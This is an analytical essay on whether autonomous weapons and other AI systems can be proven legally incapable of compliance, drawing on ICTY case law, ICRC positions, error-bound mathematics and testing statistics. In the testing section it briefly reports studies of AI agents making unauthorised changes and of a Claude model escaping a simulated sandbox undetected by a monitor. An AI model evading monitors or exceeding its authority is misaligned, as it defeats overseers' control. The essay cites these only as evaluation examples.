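A circle with a radius of 1,000 metres covers about 314 hectares, and one rocket's bomblets cover two. If rockets fell evenly over the circle, only about one in 157 would cover a given building at its centre. Real rockets bunch somewhat towards the point of aim, so the true odds were probably better, but still far too low for an attack on a single ministry. The Serb army reported that it had fired at the Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and the airport. The judges found that it had hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park.

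Martić's lawyers argued that Zagreb contained military targets. The ICTY judges called this irrelevant, given the nature of the weapon. In their June 2007 judgment, they concluded that the Orkan could not hit specific targets because of its characteristics and "the firing range in this specific instance", and called it an indiscriminate weapon.

The evidence supports only the first conclusion, which covers a rocket at the end of its range. The second is worded as if it covered every use of the rocket. If the error shrinks in proportion to distance, which is a simplification, the circle would have a radius of 500 metres from 25 kilometres, and about one rocket in 39 would cover the building. That is four times the share at full range, but still useless against a ministry in a city. Against an armoured brigade spread over three square kilometres of empty country, most rockets would land among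 the tanks even from 50 kilometres. Whether anyone can direct the Orkan at a "specific military objective" therefore depends on the range, the size of the objective and who lives around it.

The judges were deciding whether Martić was guilty of attacking civilians, and they held that a court can infer a direct attack on civilians from the indiscriminate character of the weapon. They only needed to know what the rocket could do when fired from Vojnić at Zagreb. A reviewer who cited the case as proof that the Orkan is unlawful by nature would be claiming more than the dispersion figures establish.

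The evidence was also unusually convenient. Gunners have firing tables, and the Orkan's error increases with distance to the target, which anyone can measure on a map. A learned system's errors may depend on light, weather, paint, posture and unforeseen combinations of these, so a reviewer can't expect to settle the question with a table based on one variable.

### Are autonomous weapons unlawful by nature?

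In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made the best-known case that fully autonomous weapons are unlawful by nature. The report concluded that such weapons, which it said did not yet exist, would appear to be incapable of abiding by key principles of international humanitarian law.

The argument starts from the fact that many fighters now wear no uniform, so a person's legal status often depends on what he is doing and what he intends. Soldiers judge intentions partly by understanding other people. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game and hold fire, whereas a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. A sharper camera would not help a machine that lacks this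 understanding. IHL also prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and Human Rights Watch doubted that programmers could prepare a machine for the endless variety of situations that require this comparison.

Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, replied in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2013. He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing a weapon that is unlawful in itself with the unlawful use of a weapon. A commander could lawfully send an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers at all against a tank formation in a remote desert, or against warships far from any shipping lane. Autonomy does not prevent a commander from directing a weapon at a military objective. Schmitt also argued that people could set cautious limits on civilian harm before launch, so the machine would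 not have to make the whole judgment itself. He added that an early ban might rule out weapons that would spare more civilians than soldiers do.

Schmitt has the stronger argument against the general claim that autonomous weapons as a class can never comply. One lawful use is enough to refute that claim, and armies already have such uses. The ICRC's latest position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), reports that armies typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. *Losing Humanity* also relied on a forecast about the abilities of machines that nobody had built.

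The desert example is a weaker defence of a particular weapon. A state with no desert, and no plan to fight in one, might buy a small drone to hunt individual fighters in towns. The drone's normal and expected use would then be in towns. If it cannot distinguish the mother from an attacker there, Schmitt's example of tanks in a desert is irrelevant. His reply therefore does not defeat the argument of Human Rights Watch when that argument is limited to weapons that a state acquires for use among civilians, though someone would still have to show that the drone can't make the distinction.

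### The ICRC's stricter test

The ICRC's test is stricter than Schmitt's, though it does not regard all autonomous weapons as unlawful. It holds that an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use "in all of the normal or expected circumstances".

Suppose a weapon is expected to be used in the desert, at sea and in towns, and can comply everywhere except in towns. Schmitt would consider it a lawful weapon that commanders must keep out of towns, but under the ICRC's wording it is indiscriminate by nature. In the notation of the ambulance example, Schmitt would condemn a weapon if *p*(*c*, *e*) stayed below *t* in every expected *e*. The ICRC would condemn it if no permitted *c* reached *t* in even one expected *e*. The ICRC's condition is far easier to prove, because the objector only has to consider the worst of the expected conditions.

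A state can narrow this gap by changing how it expects to use the weapon. If the reviewer forbids use in towns and the army obeys, towns are no longer a normal circumstance and the weapon passes the ICRC's test as well. The outcome then depends largely on whether the army would keep to the restriction in a war that was going badly. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because the ICRC describes a recent trend towards loosening the limits on where armies use autonomous weapons and against what.

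The ICRC also argues, about machine learning in particular, that if a weapon is too opaque for its user to understand, predict or explain what it will do, the user cannot direct it at a specific military objective, and launching it is "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC applies this argument above all to weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, and to swarms whose members produce behaviour that nobody designed. It concludes that such weapons would "likely be indiscriminate by nature".

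This objection goes beyond unpredictability, because the legal test is whether the user can direct the weapon. But it is strongest for systems that keep learning in the field. A model with fixed weights does not change during the attack, and testers can at least measure how often it errs in given conditions. Even if nobody can explain any of its outputs, a commander may still know that it mistakes ambulances for trucks three times in a hundred at night.

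The argument's reach therefore depends on what "understand" means. The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with guided bombs, whose users need to know whether the guidance relies on satellite signals or a laser to judge how jamming or smoke will affect it. Users can learn the conditions in which some trained models fail, too. If users had to be able to explain each output, the rule would probably exclude every large neural network, including those that make fewer mistakes than the soldiers they replace. The ICRC's proposed treaty would ban weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, so someone would have to decide what is sufficient.

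The ICRC comes closer to Human Rights Watch on weapons that target people. An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a general profile of a target. The ICRC thinks this is "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile with the duty to distinguish, because human movement and behaviour in war vary without limit. It proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others, for example to places without civilians. The Geneva talks take place under the CCW, a 1980 treaty. On 20 November 2026 the ICRC (2026) regretted that the treaty's Review Conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

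A week after the Geneva experts finished their report in September, Russia's delegate said that international humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, that he had heard no convincing argument for additional prohibitions or restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. According to the United Nations transcript, he also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harmful effects of force, but he offered no evidence.

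The United States agrees that existing law is the right framework, but wants states to work out in more detail how it applies. Its delegate told the same meeting that the experts had needed more time on this, and on when and how states should review modified systems. Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that in March the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". This wording describes the conduct of the person who launches a weapon. A commander might exercise good faith and care with a weapon that turns out to be unable to comply, so the phrase cannot replace a test of the weapon itself.

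### "Not reliable enough"

In early 2026 the US Department of War pressed the AI company Anthropic to change its terms for military use of its model, Claude. The terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". During the dispute Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. According to Varella, he added that the oversight mechanisms that would protect civilians and soldiers "don't exist today".

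Amodei's statement that frontier models are not reliable enough is a weaker claim than saying they cannot comply with the law of war. Reliability is a matter of degree, and a system that is not reliable *enough* may still do the right thing most of the time. Amodei gave no failure rate, threshold or operating conditions, so his statement does not establish whether a frontier model could safely pick out warships on an empty sea.

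The remark about oversight makes the problem look even less inherent, because oversight mechanisms are part of a configuration and someone may build them later without changing the model's weights. The word "today" also limits the judgment to the models and safeguards of early 2026.

Amodei's statement could be read as coming close to a claim of incapacity. If no frontier model of the time, in any configuration without human oversight, could reach the legally required pass rate in any expected use, then those systems were incapable of compliance, at least for the time being. Amodei may have believed this, but he said only that the systems were unreliable, not that they would fall short in every configuration and every expected use.

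Amodei's judgment still deserves some weight as evidence. A developer knows its own models better than most critics do, and Amodei was explaining why his company would turn down a powerful customer, so he had little commercial reason to exaggerate the models' faults. A reviewer could reasonably ask Anthropic for the test results behind the judgment and refuse approval until they arrived. The reviewer would then be waiting for proof of compliance, which doesn't require finding that the weapon is unlawful by nature.

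Hours after the government moved against Anthropic, its competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Varella quotes wording, which she describes as alleged, that bars using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit depends on what the law and the department require, not on how reliable the models are. Within days, the United States was in Geneva opposing the term "human control".

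## Proof from missing information and missing controls

Suppose an engineer replaced the spring in a pressure plate with the best neural network ever trained. The network's only input would be whether something heavier than a set weight is on the plate. A soldier who has just surrendered weighs the same as he did a minute earlier, when the law still allowed an attack on him. The network would receive the same input both times, so no training could make it respond differently.

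To make this argument, a reviewer only has to show that two situations the law treats differently produce the same sensor readings. The reviewer doesn't need to see the model's weights or training data.

Anti-personnel landmines are a real-world version of this example. The treaties define them as mines that explode when a person is present, comes near or touches them, and the ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025) concludes that they cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Weight carries some information, since a soldier in full kit is much heavier than a child, but a trigger that registers only whether the load passed a low threshold discards nearly all of it. According to the ICRC, so-called smart mines, which stop working after a while, still endanger civilians indiscriminately while they are active. The timer limits how long the mine is dangerous but does not change the trigger.

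Even with mines, lawyers disagree about whether a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants is therefore unable to comply with the law. The ICRC writes only that mines are indiscriminate by nature "in the view of some". A mine in a guarded strip that no civilian can enter has no civilians to distinguish from combatants. The ICRC recounts that states first tried restrictions and precautions, then moved to a full ban because of the mines' indiscriminate effects. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 2023. Five states have recently submitted withdrawals from the ban. Tollefsen and Evans report in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that these states cited national security and military necessity, neither of which concerns what a mine's trigger can sense.

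### The lowest possible error

A camera delivers far more than a pressure plate, but the information may still fall short. Take the drone that must tell ambulances from military trucks, on a high flight at night. Suppose that its thermal camera reduces each vehicle to one of three readings, with these invented frequencies:

| Reading | Ambulances | Military trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 30% | 50% |
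| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Dim | 40% | 20% |

Suppose also that the road carries equal numbers of ambulances and trucks. A model achieves the lowest possible error rate by choosing, for each reading, the vehicle type that produces it more often. It therefore labels bright vehicles as trucks, which is wrong for 30% of ambulances, and dim vehicles as ambulances, which is wrong for 20% of trucks. Both types produce medium readings equally often, so the model is wrong about half of the 30% of vehicles that give one. Across all vehicles, the error rate is 15% + 10% + 15% = 40%.

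The general formula uses the total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart two distributions are. If *P*(*x*) is how often ambulances produce the input *x*, and *Q*(*x*) how often trucks do, then

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

where the sum runs over every possible input. TV is 0 if the two kinds of vehicle produce identical inputs and 1 if they never produce the same one. In the table it is ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2.

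With equally common classes, the best guess on input *x* contributes an error of ½*P*(*x*) or ½*Q*(*x*), whichever is smaller. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the difference between them. Adding up over all inputs therefore gives

lowest possible error = (1 − TV)/2

which is 40% when TV is 0.2. A better sensor with a TV of 0.98 would bring it down to 1%. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error rate, and *BOLT* (2025) gives the general form for any number of classes in any proportions. It applies to every model, of any size, because a model has only the sensor's reading to work with.

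### From average error to the legal requirement

A low average error doesn't show that a system acts legally. If 95% of the vehicles were trucks, a system that classified every vehicle as a truck would be wrong only 5% of the time, but it would attack every ambulance.

TV also limits the legally relevant quantity. Under any firing rule, the share of trucks attacked can exceed the share of ambulances attacked by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a drone that has to attack half the trucks will therefore attack at least 30% of the ambulances. This limit does not depend on how many trucks or ambulances are on the road. A drone that never fires satisfies it because both shares are zero.

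On high flights at night, the drone's model on its own spared 70% of ambulances while attacking half the trucks. If TV really is 0.2 on those flights, no model could spare more ambulances while attacking as many trucks, so retraining would waste money. To spare 99% of ambulances and still attack half the trucks, the drone would need inputs with a TV of at least 0.49.

The radio filter raised the figure to 97% because it gave the drone another input. If a system attacks 50% of trucks and 3% of ambulances, the camera and radio together must have a TV of at least 0.47. The incapacity is therefore a property of the sensor and the model together. A reviewer who establishes that the camera's TV is 0.2 has shown that no model can comply using that camera alone, at that height, at night, but has not shown this for other inputs or conditions.

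The owner might escape it by having the drone fly lower or look twice. If the camera's errors on the two looks are independent, the table gives a TV of 0.28 for the pair of readings and a minimum error of 36%. If a given ambulance always produces the same reading, the second look adds nothing. People on the ground can change the inputs too. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) considers how medical units might mark themselves for autonomous weapons. An emblem that the drone's camera can detect would separate the two distributions without any change to the drone, but an enemy could make the distributions more alike again by putting the same emblem on trucks.

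A high TV does not prove that a system can comply. With a TV of 0.98, some firing rule attacks at least 98% of the trucks and at most 2% of the ambulances, but training may never find that rule.

### Missing controls

A system can also fail because it has no way to take an action the law requires. Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If a weapon cannot turn away, switch off or destroy itself after launch, no model inside it can cancel or suspend the attack, even if the model correctly identifies the target as an ambulance.

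Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but armies use shells lawfully. The difference is mostly the time between firing and impact. Suppose civilians turn up near a target at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that they arrive within a minute of firing is about 0.2%, but within six hours it is about 45%. A weapon that circles for six hours with no way to break off therefore has a failure rate that better recognition would not reduce. A mine may wait for years. Tollefsen and Evans contrast mines with precision-guided systems, which armies can reposition or redirect as conditions change.

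Missing controls are easier to prove than missing information, because an engineer can usually list everything a machine is able to do. They are also easier to fix. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, describe a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that its maker, Nest Labs, recalled in 2014. Users could silence it by waving a hand, and tests showed that other movements could switch it off by accident. No sensor can recognise a wave with complete accuracy, but the product was dangerous because it lacked a failsafe against accidental deactivation. Raji and colleagues class this as an engineering failure and put impossible tasks in a separate category.

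A missing control is therefore inherent only where adding it would defeat the weapon's purpose. An army might buy a drone without a radio link because it expects the enemy to jam every frequency. A link would in theory let a human recall the drone, but it would fail under the expected jamming. Even then, the drone could carry its own abort mechanism, and its compliance would again depend on whether its sensors can detect when to abort.

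### Products that supposedly can never work

Some critics make the same kind of claim about commercial AI. Raji and colleagues started from a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and sorted 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 by how the technology had failed. One of their categories is the impossible task, for which "no specific AI developed for the task can ever possibly work". They call a task conceptually impossible if no plausible connection exists between the data and what the system is meant to predict, and give the example of an attempt to infer "criminality" from a person's face, announced at Harrisburg University in 2020. Other tasks are practically impossible because the necessary data do not exist or nobody can get them. They put many predictive policing tools in this second group, because accurate records of when and where crimes happen do not exist and, in their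 view, never will.

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, calls such products "Impossible AI" and follows three cases: systems that infer emotion or personality, predictive policing, and systems that infer gender or sexuality. Sharma provisionally accepts earlier critics' classifications of these systems and does not try to prove them.

The cases relate to the error bound in different ways. If no trait of "criminality" exists, nobody can sort people into the two classes that the formula compares, however much information they have. Predictive policing lacks an adequate record of outcomes. Police data show where officers went and what people reported, so a developer who trained a model on them could not tell whether it predicted crime or police activity. That is a good reason to reject a vendor's accuracy figures, but it shows only that nobody can check the system, not that the system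 is incapable of compliance. Raji and colleagues also say that a task may be practically impossible for some developers but not others, as when fragmented American health records keep a medical tool from working, and an obstacle of this kind isn't inherent.

Emotion recognition comes closest to the ambulance problem. According to Sharma, the systems rely on "Basic Emotion Theory", which claims a uniform link between facial expressions and inner states, and research has repeatedly contradicted it. People who feel the same emotion make different faces, and the link varies between cultures. Still, a variable link can carry some information. Suppose 30% of angry people scowl and 10% of everyone else does. For a model that sees only whether someone scowls, the TV between the two groups is 0.2, so if half the people are angry, its error is at least 40%. Such a model would be useless for judging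 an employee, but it could still do better than chance. Calling the task impossible is therefore an overstatement unless the claim specifies the accuracy that the product promises.

The European Union did not treat emotion recognition as impossible. The first draft of its AI Act required little more than telling people when such a system was in use. Campaigners objected that this would legitimise a practice with almost no scientific basis, and the Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, also express doubts about the science. The final Act prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education but, by Sharma's account, exempts uses to detect, prevent and investigate crime. It would be odd for lawmakers to let the police use systems they believed could never work. The ban makes more sense as a judgment that the systems are too unreliable for places where people can't easily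 refuse them.

Both papers admit that impossibility is hard to establish. Raji and colleagues say that arguments for impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds and may need support from evidence of other failures. Sharma observes that even for emotion recognition, where the science is relatively clear, many people in research and industry think the obstacles can be overcome.

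### When experts were wrong about what an image contains

Some history supports the view that missing information is a hurdle rather than proof of incapability. Eye doctors have examined retinas since the mid-1800s without noticing any reliable difference between men's and women's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks identified sex with an AUC of 0.97 in each of two further groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018.

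Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, called the task "previously inconceivable" to specialists. They repeated it with a commercial tool that requires no programming and reached an AUC of 0.93. Their model correctly identified 88.8% of one sex and misclassified 16.4% of the other, and the difference between these rates means TV is at least 0.72 on their test images. On 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, where many patients had diseased retinas, the same calculation gives at least 0.56. The model also correctly classified 77% of the photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess.

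Models trained on far fewer photographs have done much worse. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) lists AUCs of 0.60 for a model trained on 2,170 images, 0.73 for 3,306, 0.93 for 173,819 and 0.97 for about 1.8 million. Dataset size does not explain all of the difference, since the paper's own model reached 0.75 with only 2,071 images. But a reviewer who had seen only the 0.60 result, and knew that ophthalmologists do no better than chance, could easily have concluded that the photographs contained almost no information about sex.

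Radiologists made a similar mistake about chest X-rays. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, describe a widely held, unspoken belief among radiologists that it is almost impossible to identify a patient's race from a medical image. They trained networks to predict self-reported race from three collections of chest X-rays, covering about 209,000 patients. For Black patients, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on images from the collection a network was trained on, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on images from a different collection.

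The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. A patient's age, sex, diseases and build together gave about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, barely affected performance, and in most cases one ninth of the picture worked nearly as well as the whole. Networks also did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

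Later work suggests that part of the signal comes from how hospitals take the images. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links the predictions to technical settings, and *RadDiff* (2026), which compared images of White and Asian patients, attributes them largely to non-biological factors. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex from heart ultrasound videos generalised to other institutions, but predictions of race did not. Gichoya and colleagues partly answer this concern, because their X-ray networks did generalise and two of their datasets came from places that imaged all patients in the same way.

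Who is right hardly matters for an argument from missing information, because the images contained information that the experts had thought absent, whether it came from the patient's body or the machine's settings. It matters a great deal for a weapon in the field, since a signal that depends on incidental circumstances can vanish when those circumstances change.

The X-ray result also weakens one of the arguments for Impossible AI. Sharma argues that no one can map a subjective social construct, such as sexuality, to physical features. Gichoya and colleagues also define race as a social, political and legal construct, yet their networks predicted it from X-rays. The argument from social constructs alone therefore cannot rule out a model that infers sexuality from a photograph, although the X-ray result does not show that such a model is possible.

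A model may lack information that its input contains. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze it, and trained only a final layer to predict race from the features the network had extracted. The AUC was about 0.64, far below the 0.98 that Gichoya and colleagues got by training whole networks to predict race. A reviewer who examined only the frozen network could therefore badly underestimate how well a retrained one would predict race from the same X-rays.

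### What an estimate of TV would need

To prove incapacity, a reviewer needs an upper limit on TV. A successful model, such as Korot and colleagues', establishes only a lower limit. If a model fails, that establishes no limit, because a better one might succeed.

Estimation is easy for the three-reading camera. Ten thousand recordings of each kind of vehicle, with every vehicle's true identity confirmed, would fix each share in the table to within about one percentage point. The same method fails for full images because no two photographs are identical. Counting would show no overlap between ambulances and trucks and give a TV of 1, even if the pictures were pure noise.

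The exact calculation requires the true distributions, which *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) says people rarely know in real problems. *BOLT* notes that even when the distributions are known, the computation is hard if the input consists of many numbers. Researchers have worked on estimates from limited data since the 1970s, but *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) still calls the task "inherently difficult".

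One established method uses a very simple classifier, which finds the most similar example in a labelled collection and copies its label. If *R* is this classifier's error with two classes, then the lowest possible error is at least

(1 − √(1 − 2*R*))/2

so an *R* of 48% would mean that no model could get below 40%. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) used a bound of this type to assess defences against eavesdroppers who try to work out which websites people visit. The guarantee holds only as the collection grows without limit. With a few thousand images, an *R* of 48% may mean only that the collection is too small, or that the measure of similarity picks up sky and road surface and misses the vehicle.

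A physical argument is more promising. An engineer could use the lens, the height and the sensor noise to calculate how much of any difference between two vehicles survives in the image. If an ambulance and a truck each fill two pixels, and the noise is larger than any plausible difference in their heat, TV must be low. The engineer still has to know every way the vehicles differ, including engine temperature and the distances their drivers keep, and this is the step where the radiologists went wrong. The reviewer would also have to repeat the calculation for every combination of a sensor the rules permit and a place where the owner expects to use the drone, since a high enough TV in any one of them would defeat the proof.

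## What test results can and cannot show

A reviewer who cannot calculate how much information the drone's camera captures can still fly the drone past vehicles and count its mistakes. The count is good evidence of how the drone performs in the configuration and conditions tested, but it may be very weak evidence about the other configurations and conditions that a finding of incapacity has to cover.

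### How a test campaign works

The reviewer first specifies one configuration to test, including the software version, firing threshold and radio filter, and one set of operating conditions, such as high flights over a particular road on winter nights.

The reviewer next samples test vehicles, which should resemble the traffic on that road in type, load, wear and spacing, because the result will apply only to the mix of cases sampled. The trials should also be independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds in another. Three hundred video frames of the same ambulance are closer to one trial than to 300, since a model that misclassifies the ambulance as a truck in one frame will probably do so in the next.

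Someone then has to score each trial as compliant or not, and different scoring rules can produce very different rates. One example comes from research on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured attempted and completed violations in separate simulated settings. On more complex tasks, the model Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases but completed one in 41%. For the duty to spare ambulances, the reviewer should count attempts, because a drone that fires at an ambulance and misses has still attacked it.

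The score also has to reflect whether the system did its job. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office-style tasks. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs. In 77.8% of runs they did so while staying within their authority, and in the other 11.4% they also made an unauthorised change. Unclear instructions explain many of these changes. On the 156 tasks with no ambiguity, only 4.1% of the successful runs included one.

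Refusals are harder to score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, without setting off an automatic monitor. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures for the weakest sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. It escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of the remaining runs, or about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the better guide to what the model can do when it tries, because the 16% also counts the runs in which it refused.

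### Three hundred failures in a row

After scoring, the reviewer can put a bound on the drone's true rate of compliance. Even if the drone fails to comply in all 300 trials, that rate may still be above zero, since a drone that complies once in a thousand trials would usually fail 300 in a row.

If the drone complies with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, so the reviewer looks for the value of *p* at which it falls to 5%:

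(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the drone fails all 300 trials, the reviewer can state with 95% confidence that its compliance rate is below 0.99%, because any higher rate would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. Ten failures in a row would give an upper bound of 26%, and 3,000 would give 0.1%. A single compliant trial among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

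The 95% confidence level means that reviewers who always calculate the bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of campaigns. The probability that this particular drone complies less than 1% of the time may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the reviewer knew before the test. A legal standard such as "more likely than not" concerns the probability that a fact is true, so a confidence level alone cannot establish whether the evidence meets it.

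The bound also applies to an average over the sampled cases, which can hide a condition in which the drone does well. Suppose that one winter night in 120 is so cold and clear that an ambulance's heated cabin stands out, and that the drone always complies on those nights and never on others. If the reviewer picks a night at random for each trial, there is an 8% chance that all 300 trials fail. Yet the drone would be capable of compliance, because its owner could choose to fly it only on those nights.

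### Configurations that nobody tested

The formula contains only the compliance rate of the configuration that the reviewer tested. Suppose the manufacturer also sells a second camera, which the reviewer left off, and that two drones both fail every trial without it. The camera would solve the problem for one drone and make no difference to the other. Even 300 million trials without the camera would only tighten the bound on the tested configuration, and the reviewer still could not tell which of the two drones is on the runway.

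The reviewer could test more configurations, but ten settings with two positions each make 1,024 combinations, which would take 307,200 flights at 300 trials per combination. Even that is too few, because each bound would have only 95% confidence, and about 50 of the 1,024 might be wrong. To keep the chance that any bound is wrong to 5%, the reviewer would need 988 trials per combination, or about a million flights, for one set of operating conditions.

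Sampling configurations at random does not solve this. If the reviewer picks 300 at random and none can comply, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all configurations can. If there are a million permitted configurations, nearly 10,000 might still comply, and the manufacturer's engineers will be looking for them.

To extend a result to untested configurations, the reviewer needs to know something about how the drone works. The drone fires when a vehicle's score for "truck" exceeds a threshold, so it would attack any ambulance at a threshold of 0.5 that it attacks at 0.6. If it attacks too many ambulances at 0.6, it will also attack too many at every lower threshold, and the reviewer doesn't need to test those. The physical limits of a sensor can support a similar argument. Prompts and further training can't be ordered so simply, so failed tests leave open whether better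 prompts or more training would make the system comply.

### Unreliability is easier to prove

Tests can show that a drone misses a legal threshold even if it complies most of the time. Suppose it must spare at least 99% of ambulances, and it attacks seven in 300 trials. A drone that met the threshold would attack seven or more at most about 3% of the time, so the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence that this drone falls short in these conditions. That is enough to stop the night missions.

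Even very reliable drones will probably commit a violation over many decisions. At 99.9% compliance per decision, the chance of 1,000 independent decisions without a violation is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Fifty drones that each make 20 decisions a night would reach 1,000 in one night. After five nights, the chance of no violations is below 1%.

It takes much more testing to show that a system *is* reliable. The reviewer needs 299 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the drone complies at least 99% of the time, and 2,995 to show that it complies at least 99.9% of the time. If one violation occurs, showing 99.9% takes more than 4,700 trials.

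### How many miles driverless cars would need

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to safety*, where Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used human drivers as the benchmark. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

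For such rare events, the bound for zero failures is about 3 divided by the number of trials, in this case miles driven. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

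It takes far longer to show that the cars are somewhat better than people. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would still kill people, and the two rates would be hard to tell apart. According to Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?*, that would take 8 billion kilometres of driving, or about 225 years for a fleet of 100 cars running day and night. The same fleet would need about 12 years to drive the 275 million miles, though Waymo's much larger driverless fleet has since driven distances on that scale.

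Evidence that driverless cars were less safe than human drivers would arrive sooner than evidence that they were as safe. If the cars were exactly as safe, the probability of four or more deaths in the first 100 million miles would be only about 2.5%, so four deaths in that distance would be strong evidence that they were worse.

Critics objected to the calculation from the start, and Driverless Future called conclusions of this kind untenable as they stood. The more useful objection for regulators comes from *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, which points out that developers keep revising their software, so no fixed version will drive hundreds of millions of miles until fleets are truly massive. It still treats tests of one version as some evidence about the next, because the two are very similar. But a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers,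 warns that every software update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience.

Both can be right, depending on what the update changed, and the same goes for a record of failures.

Another engineer in the same discussion thinks Kalra and Paddock's approach is unrealistic because it ignores everything about a car except its mileage, though he finds the simple calculation useful for exposing safety claims that rest on far too little evidence. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so he thinks it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. A reviewer could treat a finding of incapacity the same way, starting from what engineers know about the drone's sensors and asking how much the failed trials add.

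### Ceilings and floors

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mostly identify the hardest tasks a model can do at least some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure how consistently a model succeeds at easy ones. Its 544 questions are simple for people and come in groups of four close variants. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

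The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, these five averaged 86%, ranging from about 80% to 92%. Weaker models dropped much further. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest consistent score was 18.6%, although all 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough.

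If one of these models miscounts the mugs on this exam, it would usually succeed on another try or with a slightly different picture, so concluding that it can't count mugs would nearly always be wrong. The failures are evidence of how badly the model can perform, but a claim of incapacity is about the best it can do, and the failures provide little evidence about that.

But one success in four tries is far below a legal pass rate such as 99%. The consistent score doesn't show whether a system can comply either, because it averages over many kinds of question, and a model with a poor average may be almost perfect on one kind. The reviewer needs the compliance rate under the system's best permitted conditions, which benchmarks seldom report.

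How Kelly and colleagues chose their questions also limits what the 86% means. They wrote each family around a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. The exam therefore contains easy questions that models are prone to get wrong, so the consistent score on ordinary easy questions would probably be higher. Armies that build test sets from known failures will face the same problem. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often a system will fail in the field.

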